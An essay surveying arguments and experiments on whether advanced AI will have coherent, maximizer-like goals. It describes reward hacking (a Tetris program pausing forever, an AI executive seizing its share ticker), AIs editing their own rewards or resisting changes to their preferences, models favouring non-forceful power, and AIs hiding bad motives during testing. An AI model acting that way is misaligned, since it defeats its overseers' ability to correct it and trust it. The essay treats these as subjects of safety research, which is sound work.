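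Other researchers compare training to a single human life. In this comparison, the reward that programmers write corresponds to people's innate rewards, such as the taste of sugar, and the AI's motives correspond to an adult's values. Crude rewards and experience can together produce quite specific values. For example, most people who grow up with a sister come to care about her, even though no gene identifies her.

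| | Evolution comparison | Lifetime comparison |
|---|---|---|
| What resembles AI training | Many generations of natural selection | One person's learning from birth |
| What resembles the training reward | Leaving descendants | Innate rewards, such as food and company |
| What resembles the trained AI | A person with inherited drives | An adult with learned values |
| Lesson | The AI may want something very different from what its makers rewarded | The AI's motives depend on rewards and experiences that its makers partly control |

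Byrnes prefers the lifetime comparison for the AI systems he expects. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he explains that evolution influenced people's behaviour in two steps. It produced their innate drives, and those drives then shaped what each person came to want. Programmers will be able to write an AI's drives directly, which leaves one step. Byrnes thinks one step is probably better than two, but that nobody knows which drives to write.

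The comparisons also differ in how long a mistake lasts. Evolution gave people a sweet tooth long before there were supermarkets, and it has had little time to correct it. A person who keeps learning can correct a mistaken desire by acting on it and being disappointed. Byrnes therefore thinks that if an AI never stopped learning, a mismatch between its desires and its reward would matter mainly in two situations. The AI might do something irreversible, such as editing its own reward function, or it might deliberately avoid an experience that would change its desires, as people do when they refuse an addictive drug. He still worries that programmers will write the wrong reward, which more learning wouldn't fix.

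Current language models are more like evolution's products in this respect, because developers do most of the training before release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes tattooed on his body.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that the sudden rise in human abilities is poor evidence that AI will take a "sharp left turn", in which its abilities suddenly leap ahead and its good behaviour doesn't keep up. Some writers who fear such a turn cite how quickly, in evolutionary terms, human abilities rose. Pope replies that in other species, what each generation learns is lost when it dies, so only genes carry information forward. Humans escaped this limit by passing on what they learned, and their abilities rose quickly as a result. His argument holds if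 AI developers have never faced the same limit, and they mostly haven't, since they can train each new model on everything the last one learned from. But a model that forgets each conversation still loses what it worked out there, so some of the limit remains.

### Turner and Pope's case for studying people

Turner and Pope, who proposed shard theory, argued in 2022 that the way people form values is the best evidence about how an intelligent system can come to value anything. Every theory about the motives of future machines is speculative, but people already exist, and many of them care about particular friends and would refuse a drug that made them happy at those friends' expense. Some mechanism must produce these traits, so researchers can look for it knowing that it exists.

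Turner and Pope wanted a mechanistic explanation, not only an evolutionary one. Saying that people are kind because selection favoured kindness explains why the trait exists, but not how a child acquires it. A mechanistic explanation would identify the rewards involved, the experiences that nearly all children have, and what children already understand when they have those experiences. An engineer who knew all this could change these factors to produce different values. Turner and Pope had only parts of such an explanation.

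Critics replied that the mechanisms behind human kindness probably wouldn't work in a very powerful machine. For example, a healthy person has reason to support protections for the sick because she may fall ill. A machine that couldn't be weakened would have no such reason, and people's treatment of animals is a discouraging precedent. The theory's defenders pointed to vegans and to parents, who have enormous power over their babies. These examples show that care can survive a great difference in power, but not that it usually does, since parents have instincts about their own children and most people eat meat.

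Another critic objected that AI won't undergo the evolution that gave people empathy. The defenders answered that engineers built aeroplanes without evolving them from birds. No bird can lift a ton, but the principles that keep a bird in the air also work for much larger machines. This is a good answer, because a mechanism's origin doesn't limit where else it can work, but nobody yet has a theory of human values as good as the theory of flight.

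One defender also estimated how much room for improvement there might be. Picking the most considerate of 1,000 people takes about ten halvings of the group, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. That is very little selection compared with what training applies to an AI, yet that person is far more considerate than average. So whatever makes people considerate could probably be much stronger. Choosing the right person is difficult, though, because a ranking based on how people treat their equals might not identify whoever would behave best with absolute power.

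Byrnes starts from a similar idea in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. If people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like machines probably can too, and if people can't, the situation is hopeless anyway. This is a sensible reason to study human values when designing AI, but a much weaker basis for predicting what AI will be like, since developers may build systems that lack whatever makes people considerate.

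### What is different about AI

Both arguments from humans assume that the same causes operate in people and in trained AI systems. Several differences between the two bear on this assumption, and they don't all favour the same side.

A language model first learns to predict human text. If the next letter in a passage is "a", training makes the model more likely to output "a" there, so it learns to produce the text it observes. *Foom & Doom 2* stresses that human learning is very different. Hearing a sentence teaches a person which sounds to expect, not how to move her tongue. People do imitate each other, but only when they want to. A girl may take up skateboarding because someone she admires does it, or avoid it because someone she despises does.

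A language model could therefore copy both inconsistency and ambition from human writing, even if neither is related to capability. This makes the conclusions of both arguments more likely for language models, but it weakens both as arguments about capable learners in general. The copying is also imperfect, since the training text includes fiction and tables of data, and unusual prompts can make a model respond as no person would.

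**Social drives.** Byrnes imagines someone without social drives watching Ahmed queue for ice cream. She learns that standing in the queue leads to ice cream, and she will join it if she wants some. Most people would have other reactions too, such as pity if Ahmed looked sad, or a wish to fit in with the queue. A machine without such drives would have no innate taste for rank, which weakens the argument from ambition. If Byrnes is right about the student who wants to be a doctor, it would also lack the pride that keeps people working on long plans. But it would lack the restraint that comes from approval reward as well, so the good behaviour of most people would be no reassurance about the machine. (Byrnes guesses that the genes for compassion and norm-following do the work of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code, though nobody has written them.)

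**Rewards for finishing tasks.** After training a model to predict text, developers train it by reinforcement on tasks a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes tests. People have no innate reward for anything like this. Learners often find ways to get the reward without doing the task, as when a program playing Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing.

This difference mainly weakens the argument from inconsistency. People rarely lose much through their contradictory choices, but training can penalize a model for wasted effort millions of times. The model may still become consistent only about the tasks it trains on, like a dealer who is consistent about sports cards but not about wine. Training on long tasks also directly teaches a model to carry out long plans, so it could do this without any of the motives that help people do it.

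Hardly any of our ancestors had more children because they could finish an eleven-year project, but companies will pay for AI that can. Byrnes writes of a "quadrillion-dollar market" for systems that could invent new sciences and industries as humanity has. People's limited persistence is therefore a poor guide to how persistent AI will become. But customers are paying for competence and don't need the system to have one overriding purpose. A law firm would want an AI assistant that worked on a case for months and dropped it at once when the client settled. So commercial pressure supports the part of the argument from ambition about long plans more than the part about power.

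When Marta learns to weld, nobody else gains the skill. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects billions of humanlike intelligences that can copy themselves and merge what they have learned. Copying weakens the argument from inconsistency because it makes exploitation much more practical. A trader who wants to use Ines as a money pump has to study her first, and can then take only a few dollars from her. If a million copies of a shopping program shared her inconsistent preferences, a trader could study one copy and exploit them all, so the program's owners would have a strong reason to fix it.

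**Self-modification.** People can change their motives only slowly and indirectly, for example by moving to a town where everyone goes running. This may be why they remain inconsistent, which weakens the case that capable AIs would be inconsistent too. A program that could edit itself might remove its contradictions, or it might take control of its reward. One of Turner and Pope's critics imagined an AI chief executive rewarded according to the company's share price on a ticker. While weak, it would raise the price by running the company well, but once strong enough, it would take over the ticker. Still, an agent that could change its motives might not want to, just as DragonGod would refuse a pill to become a maximizer.

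Children spend years among stronger and more knowledgeable people, so they can learn to cooperate before they could gain much by force. As adults, they live among equals. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that the norms and institutions that constrain people don't constrain AI agents. An AI that never depended on anyone might therefore be more ruthless than the human record suggests. But rivalry among equals also causes much human ambition, as when governments competed for uranium. An AI would have this reason to seek power if it competed with other AIs, but not if it had no rivals.

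**One species.** Like the separate origins of farming, the eight billion people alive today aren't independent tests of what capable agents are like. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent observations a sample of n related ones is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between any two members of the sample. If belonging to one species gave people a correlation of 0.2 on some trait, compared with capable agents of every possible kind, then eight billion people would be worth about five independent agents. At 0.5 they would be worth two. Nobody knows the real figure, but studying more people does little to improve the evidence.

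Both arguments generalize from people to AI, and having so few independent cases weakens that generalization. Language models aren't a second independent sample, because they learned from human writing.

### Imitation or planning

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that the most capable AI will differ from people in a way that makes it dangerous.

1. A system that founds companies or invents new sciences has to find actions that work, and it won't find them by chance.
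2. Only two methods of finding them work in practice. One is imitative learning from skilled people, and the other is consequentialist planning, which means searching for actions that bring about a wanted future.
3. Imitative learning can't take a system far beyond what people already know.
4. So a system that goes far beyond human knowledge must rely on consequentialist planning.
5. Consequentialist planning is ruthless unless designers prevent it, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

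Byrnes is mainly concerned with future "brain-like" systems that would learn by reinforcement without starting from human text. He thinks current language models aren't ruthless because they mostly imitate people, who generally aren't ruthless. But he expects developers to replace these models or rebuild them as planners, because people will pay for discoveries that imitation can't provide. He uses humanity as an example of what planning can do. People invented language, science and industry with brains like those of their ancestors in Pleistocene Africa, without being given training data.

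Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* distinguishes preferences about how the world turns out from preferences about other things, such as one's own conduct. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend has a preference about conduct and may use all her intelligence to satisfy it. Byrnes expects any superintelligence to have some preferences about the future, but thinks it could have both kinds, so he doesn't conclude that it would be an ideal maximizer of future outcomes.

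Byrnes considers three reasons to expect capable agents to have preferences only about the future. The first is that agents with only these preferences would outcompete others. Byrnes replies that the mathematician John von Neumann cared about other things, yet an AI equal to a million fast copies of him could stop any rival from ever appearing. The second is that preferences about the future would crowd out the rest once an agent reflected on them. Byrnes has seen no good argument for this, since an agent that cares about how it acts can also use its intelligence to protect that value. The third is that training favours whatever gets the most reward. Byrnes takes this seriously for the usual kind of reward, which depends only on an agent's observed behaviour. He thinks people are an exception because their innate rewards also depend on their thoughts.

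So even a leading pessimist thinks highly capable agents could still have mixed motives, as people do. He disagrees with the optimists about whether any of those motives will include concern for people.

### Do language models still mostly imitate?

Several readers objected that reinforcement learning now makes up a large and growing part of language model training. Byrnes had anticipated this objection in *Foom & Doom 2*, where he gives partly invented figures for the chance that a model asked for a difficult proof will produce a correct one.

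| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After learning to predict text | 0.1% |
| After reinforcement from human or AI feedback | 1% |
| After reinforcement on tasks with checkable answers | 30% |

We can measure each stage's contribution by how many times it doubles the chance of success. Training to predict text multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, or about 156 doublings, and all later training multiplies it by 300, or about 8 doublings. By this measure, imitation contributes 95 per cent of the improvement, a little less than the 99 per cent Byrnes suggests in the same passage.

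This measure is strange, though, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is nearly useless as a mathematician, while one that succeeds three times in ten is very useful. The result also depends on the problem. If no human has come close to a proof, a model trained to predict human text might have a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding it. Raising that chance to 30 per cent would take about 38 doublings, all of which would have to come from something other than imitation. Byrnes accepts that his rule of thumb may stop holding as reinforcement grows, and says that people should then worry more about deceptive models.

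A more basic objection is that there may be ways to learn besides imitation and searching for a wanted future. For example, people often learn from things that surprise them. They also interpret new experiences using the values they already have. One reader suggested that an AI could do the same, checking everything it learned against its existing character while developers continued to train that character. Another asked why a model couldn't imitate how people invent things and acquire their restraint too.

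Byrnes answers the second suggestion in the discussion and in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). A model can imitate Joe both before and after he spends a month studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. But Byrnes thinks it can't learn from such examples how Joe learned the subject, at least not well enough to invent a new field. He also thinks good notes wouldn't make up for this. He imagines a succession of people who have never seen linear algebra trying to invent it, each working for an hour and leaving notes for the next. Absorbing the ideas takes longer than an hour, so nobody would get far enough to add to them.

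Byrnes also proposes a test in which millions of language models are left in a sealed box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, to see whether they build new sciences as humanity did. He thinks they could succeed only by continually retraining themselves on their own ideas, with some way to tell good ideas from bad ones. He argues that this process would have to depend on results, and that the influence of human text would fade.

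As an invented example, suppose the models add as much new material every century as there was human text at the start. After 99 centuries, human text would make up 1 per cent of the total. But if the continued character training that the reader wanted made up 5 per cent of the new material every century, it would still make up almost 5 per cent of the total by then. Whether 5 per cent would be enough to preserve a system's original character is an empirical question, but the shrinking share of human text doesn't by itself show that the system must lose it.

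### What the proofs of late 2026 show

Byrnes published his argument in February 2026, and AI has since made discoveries that bear on its third step. Willison (2026) reports that by August an unreleased OpenAI model had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science where no one had made progress on the main result for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists results from the released model in fields from high-dimensional geometry to lattice cryptography.

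On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is about 17 million lines that a computer can check. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran four such checks and found no errors.

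These systems have produced knowledge that no human had. Either imitation can go much further than Byrnes allowed, or language models no longer get nearly all their ability from imitation and have begun to change in the way he warned about. The second seems more likely, because a computer can check a mathematical proof and training can reward it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's opinion that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI.

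Nobody has run anything like Byrnes's sealed-box test, so his claim about it still stands. A human posed the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge guided the early work towards a promising analogy, although Claude then went much further. The proof builds on a known argument about a simpler version of the problem, and it uses published results that Rubinstein has listed. Anthropic similarly described an earlier result, which Claude found while attempting the same problem, as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. Proving a conjecture is also a narrower achievement than inventing a concept that other people build a field around.

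But the difference between these proofs and the sealed box has shrunk. Byrnes said that a system learning by itself would need ground truth to stop its errors from accumulating, and in mathematics a proof checker provides it. A group of AI systems could in principle state conjectures, prove them and learn from the proofs for a very long time without human help.

It is less clear that this would make them ruthless. A system that seeks only valid proofs can be relentless about mathematics without learning to deceive anyone, and Byrnes himself is happy to have ruthless programs play chess or design chips. His argument is stronger for work such as running a company, where an AI could improve its results by misleading customers or hiding mistakes from its owners. Mathematical discovery therefore supports the fourth step of his argument more than the fifth, which needs evidence about how models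 trained this way treat people.

### Does safety require human-like motives?

Much of this debate assumes that an AI without human motives would be dangerous. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, disputes this in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025). He is replying to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that training will give an AI a tangle of strange drives, that the world it most wanted would therefore be worthless to people, and that a superintelligence could bring that world about.

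Carlsmith finds it quite plausible, but not certain, that AI motives will be strange. One reason for doubt is that language models acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, so those concepts are available to shape the models' motives. Evolution couldn't shape human motives through a concept of genetic fitness, because people had no such concept until recently. Carlsmith also thinks that anyone who treats a model's strange behaviour as evidence of alien motives should treat its ordinary good behaviour as evidence against them.

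Carlsmith also accepts that pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with enormous power would produce a worthless world. This is a reason not to build an AI that anyone would have to trust with unlimited power. He wants AI that follows instructions safely, and he thinks the important motive for this is refusing to take certain actions, such as seizing power or resisting correction. An honest person won't tell one lie to prevent herself from telling five later. In the same way, the AI would reject a dangerous action without calculating whether it would lead to a better future.

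An AI's idea of honesty might differ from ours in odd cases and still rule out every dangerous lie the AI had a chance to tell. Similarly, an image classifier (a program that labels pictures) can mistake a slightly altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus, which no person would do, and still be reliable enough for ordinary use, including on pictures unlike those it trained on.

People provide some support for this. Marta wouldn't blackmail the councillor to get her permit, although she wants the bridge and can see that the threat might work. So an agent can plan for years and still refuse some effective means. But Carlsmith's proposal needs a machine to be able to refuse without the human feelings behind Marta's refusal, and her example doesn't show that this is possible.

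Carlsmith warns that an AI that cares about long-term results may search for a plan that its prohibitions don't quite cover, as a company may respond to a new tax law by finding a loophole. Strange motives also make an AI's behavior harder for people to predict in new situations, and an AI that is pretending to have good motives could hide the problem during testing. He is more hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, which could help researchers make later ones safe. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on the strange motives of machines smarter than people, and that anyone who has to do so should stop as soon as they can.

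## Do AI systems show the same pattern as humans?

Comparing an AI's training with evolution or childhood can suggest what the AI will be like, but researchers can also test it directly. They have given language models many of the tests that economists and psychologists give to people. The results cover a much wider range of ability than results from people can, because small, weak models and the best models can answer the same questions.

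### GPT-3.5 goes shopping

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-3.5, the model that then powered ChatGPT, a test much like the one the Dutch adults took. The model divided points between two goods, and it took the test 100 times for each of four pairs of goods. A group of 347 Americans also did the tasks. The table shows average CCEI scores, where 1 means that some utility function explains every choice.

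| Goods | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, list of 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now and money in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself and for a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the original version, GPT-3.5 came closer to perfect consistency than people did. But its scores fell when the researchers stated the same prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", or when they listed 11 combinations to choose from. Some human scores fell too, but by less. With reworded prices, GPT-3.5 tended to give more to whichever person had become more expensive to pay. Chen and colleagues speculate that it falls back on common phrases when a problem looks unfamiliar. For example, text about dividing things often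 mentions a 50-50 split, so the model may pick the midpoint.

People also come closest to maximizing when a problem keeps the same form, so GPT-3.5 exaggerated the human pattern. But it handled risk differently. People gave the better of two equally likely outcomes an estimated weight of 0.618, while GPT-3.5 gave it an estimated 0.508, close to the 0.5 that expected utility theory requires. GPT-3.5 did violate the theory on the Allais problem, but in the opposite direction from most people who violate it, which suggests that it wasn't simply copying human mistakes.

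GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that results of this kind vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that Wen found in 2025 that models became substantially less consistent when told to act as a specialist, such as an economist.

### Reading a model's utilities

A language model chooses its next word by giving every candidate a score and turning the scores into probabilities. Suppose it has to answer "A" or "B" and gives them scores u(A) and u(B). Ignoring all other words, its chance of answering "A" is

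P(A) = exp(u(A)/τ) / [exp(u(A)/τ) + exp(u(B)/τ)],

where τ, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. With scores of 2 and 1 and a temperature of 1, the model answers "A" 73 per cent of the time.

Economists have used this formula since the 1970s to describe human choices, treating the scores as utilities that they must infer from what people choose. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that researchers can read the scores directly from any model whose inner workings are public. So every language model has a utility function for any single question, but this is as trivial as saying that Shah's twitching robot has one. The utility function is informative only if an option's score stays the same when the question around it changes.

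Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between investments, answering with a single letter and no reasoning. Each investment had an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of risk. Every model reliably chose an investment with a higher expected return and lower risk, and nearly all the models had transitive preferences. But when the two investments were identical, most models strongly favoured one position in the list, usually the first. Adding a third, clearly worse investment also changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two over the other.

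These effects rarely reversed a ranking, so they would change a model's choice mainly when it was nearly indifferent between the options. People violate the rule about irrelevant options too, though most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects corrected themselves when they saw the contradiction.

All 12 models were averse to risk, to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster then trained one of them to have whatever attitude to risk they specified, and its choices matched the target closely. No one can set a person's attitude to risk this way. If developers can set a model's preferences so precisely, current models' preferences are weak evidence about those of future models.

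### Pet parrots and human lives

Investments are a narrow subject. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to compare 500 possible states of the world, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility to every outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ² to allow for inconsistent answers. The chance of preferring x to y is then

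P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a parrot has an average utility of 1, a kayak has 0, and both have a variance of 1, the model should choose the parrot about 76 per cent of the time.

The fit improved with model size. Circular preferences became rarer, falling below 1 per cent of triples in the largest models. (Random answers would make 25 per cent of triples circular, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are circular.) Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

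This is probably the best evidence in favour of the maximizer model. It covers models with a wide range of ability, and the more capable ones are more consistent, even though nobody was running money pumps on them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) also found a good fit in a later replication, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities to seven newer models, and these predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing.

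Some of the preferences were strange. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly, and they interpret the fitted utilities as values that the denial conceals. But Ines also gave different answers when choosing between bets and when pricing them, and neither answer was obviously the real one.

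### Ladders and Reddit posts

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that anyone can fit a utility function to a fixed set of answers, and that real values should extend to new cases. They took statements from the earlier study and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each to make seven-step scales. For example, an invented scale might run from a polluted river where a few more fish survive to one with water clean enough to drink. If a model prefers a modest clean-up to a new concert hall, it should also prefer a thorough clean-up to the hall.

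The models put the steps of a ladder in the right order 97 per cent of the time when they compared them with each other. They also compared every step with 30 outside statements, 20 times each. A model's preference for a step over an outside statement should never fall as the steps improve, but on average it rose without a dip in only 60 per cent of cases. Scores did not rise steadily with model size, as results for three versions of GPT-5.4 show.

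| Version of GPT-5.4 | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three versions, much as a second look helps people correct slips. But with reasoning, GLM-4.5's score fell from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60 per cent, slightly better than the standard GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

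The test is strict because a single dip anywhere on a ladder means failure. If each of the six steps up had an independent 5 per cent chance of a dip, about 74 per cent of ladders (0.95⁶) would pass, which is roughly how GPT-5.4 Mini did with reasoning. The standard version passed 41 per cent without reasoning, which corresponds to a dip at about one step in seven. The test is also too lenient in one way, since a model that always chose the concert hall would pass. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its preferences changed very little from the bottom of a ladder to the top, which may have raised its score.

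Ajayi and colleagues' results are compatible with a utility function that predicts 94 per cent of choices, because such a function can get the broad order right and still get many comparisons between neighbouring steps wrong. But their results count against the claim that size alone makes preferences consistent.

The setting also affects a model's choices. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no writing task. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. But 61 per cent of the outcomes moved between at least two settings by more than chance would explain. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other varied by a factor of about 2.5 across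 settings. The amount of money a model treated as equal to a human life could nearly double.

In a related experiment with rankings of countries, changing the writing task had a much larger effect than paraphrasing the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, was the most sensitive to the setting, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least sensitive. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the result goes against the idea that ability makes preferences less dependent on context.

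A defender of *Utility Engineering* could reply that a novelist doesn't change her values when she writes a villain's lines. A model drafting a Reddit post may likewise predict what a Reddit user would say without changing its own preferences. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in its estimate of what the user expects. The distinction may not matter much to someone who deploys the model, since its choices in that setting have the same effects either way.

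### When models have to do the work

A model can say that it prefers something without having to act on that preference. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. A model might pick one of two questions from Quora and answer it, or pick one of two pieces of professional work and begin it.

More capable models had fewer circular preferences among the Quora questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the frequency of cycles. Part of this came from weak models that usually chose the option in a certain position. Because the options were in random order, these models' choices look random and often form cycles. When Wang and colleagues left out the most biased models, the correlation for the Quora questions weakened slightly to −0.60. For the professional work it was only −0.25, which could easily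 be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues favor the results for all 20 models, because a circular preference is inconsistent whatever its cause. That standard is right if the concern is money pumps, since a trader could exploit a habit of choosing the first option. But if a model loses this habit as it improves, its values may not have become any steadier.

Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. The utilities that predicted 94 per cent of answers to a questionnaire were therefore little help in predicting effort. This differs from the human pattern, since a person who would much rather have $100 than $10 will usually work harder for it. The difference may only mean that a model doesn't expect to receive what the experimenter promises, or that it already works as hard as it can.

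Developers train these models to be helpful, but not all of the models' choices served that purpose. The models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They avoided questions when the person asking would not want to hear the honest answer. Nearly every model's favourite questions were ones that Wang and colleagues had designed to elicit the kind of thing models write when they can write anything, which is mostly contemplative essays, often about memory or attention. When the models also had web access and other tools in their free time, Opus 4.6 drew mathematical patterns and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

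These preferences don't amount to a goal of being helpful, much as people's motives don't amount to a goal of leaving descendants. The evolutionary account and shard theory would predict this in a trained system. But people also dislike alphabetizing, and a model could have picked up that dislike from their writing. Wang and colleagues had no versions of the models from before the later stages of training, so they couldn't tell when the preferences appeared.

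### Do models make the same mistake twice?

A list of odd preferences doesn't measure unity of purpose, and it is hard to think of a number that would. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, chose something narrower that they could calculate. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the researchers, and the work develops his theory that more intelligent agents are less coherent. They typically gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

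error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, over all the tasks i in a test:

error-incoherence = Σᵢ varianceᵢ / Σᵢ errorᵢ.

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes cancel out on average. Multiple-choice questions need a different measure of distance, but the idea is the same. Hägele and colleagues reason that an AI pursuing the wrong goal would err in a consistent direction, so its errors would be mostly bias, while errors that are mostly variance would look more like industrial accidents.

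The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about an AI's attitudes to things like its own survival. In every case, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because harder problems take longer, so the researchers also compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same problem. The longer attempts were about as accurate but still more incoherent. However, giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most cases.

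Results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, and the results there were noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so error-incoherence rose.

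A model can improve in every respect and still get a worse score. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100, and two models each answer it three times.

| | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 88, 90, 92 | 100 | 2.7 | 102.7 | 3% |
| New model | 99, 100, 101 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 100% |

The new model is more accurate and its answers are closer together. Its error-incoherence is 100 per cent only because it has no bias left.

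*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes this criticism with a similar example and adds that a rock would count as extremely coherent. It argues that a low error made up almost entirely of variance is no evidence that an AI won't pursue goals contrary to people's interests. The small models in the imitation experiment had a large bias because they couldn't follow the program, not because they were pursuing a different goal. It also argues that the "Hot Mess" paper emphasized the few cases where larger models were more incoherent, when in most experiments coherence improved with size or stayed the same.

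In their reply, the researchers agreed with some of this. They suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured, and accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied for superintelligence. In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues use the term "error incoherence" and describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. They still think future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals that nobody trained for.

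The critics are right that the measure is weak evidence about goals. It can even mislead, since an agent with a single goal may have high variance, like a burglar who tries a different window each night. The measure is more useful for predicting how AI systems will fail at ordinary work. If a model's mistakes differ from one attempt to the next, running it several times and combining the answers will remove many of them. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers of E attempts, the variance fell to about 1/E of the original. Combining attempts doesn't work for irreversible actions, such as sending an email.

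### Tasks that take a person days

A commenter under the critique asked how anyone could think AI was becoming less coherent when the industry judges models by how long they can keep working. The usual measure is the time horizon, estimated by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that the best public models had reached 27 hours by November 2026, on new tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. METR finds that time horizons on its tasks, which are mostly software, are doubling about every 3.6 months.

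A model's horizon can lengthen while its error-incoherence rises. Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work. With a horizon of one hour, that chance is 50 per cent. With a horizon of 27 hours, it is 1 − 0.5^(1/27), or about 2.5 per cent. The model has become much better at long tasks because it makes fewer mistakes, even if all the remaining ones are random. The amount of error limits long-range competence, while error-incoherence measures only the share of that error that is random.

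Marta's bridge took her eleven years, or roughly 22,000 working hours. A horizon of 27 hours would have to double almost ten times to reach that, which would take just under three years at METR's rate. This is not a forecast, since the trend may not continue and building a bridge is very different from writing software that a computer can check. Much of Marta's work is waiting for permits and keeping colleagues on good terms. But in under two years, the tasks that models can complete have grown from about an hour to more than a day of a person's work, and the best models still contradict themselves about rivers and concert halls. People are therefore no longer the only example of agents that can handle long tasks without making consistent choices.

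We can't infer anything about a model's motives from a longer time horizon. Developers train models on long tasks directly, so a model may match people's abilities without the pride that Byrnes thinks keeps people going.

### Power on paper and in practice

Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether models prefer outcomes that would give an AI more power. Models of all sizes moderately favoured power that didn't involve force. Larger models were generally more opposed to power gained by force, though a few capable ones were exceptions. Similarly, most people in the economic experiments wouldn't pay for power over others when it brought them no other benefit, though they disliked interference from others.

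Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their own preferences had changed. On this point they look more like ideal maximizers than people do, since people mostly let their values drift. But Trhlik and colleagues found that such preferences depended on the setting. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. When it was writing a video script, it did so for two regions, and in the other settings it did so for none.

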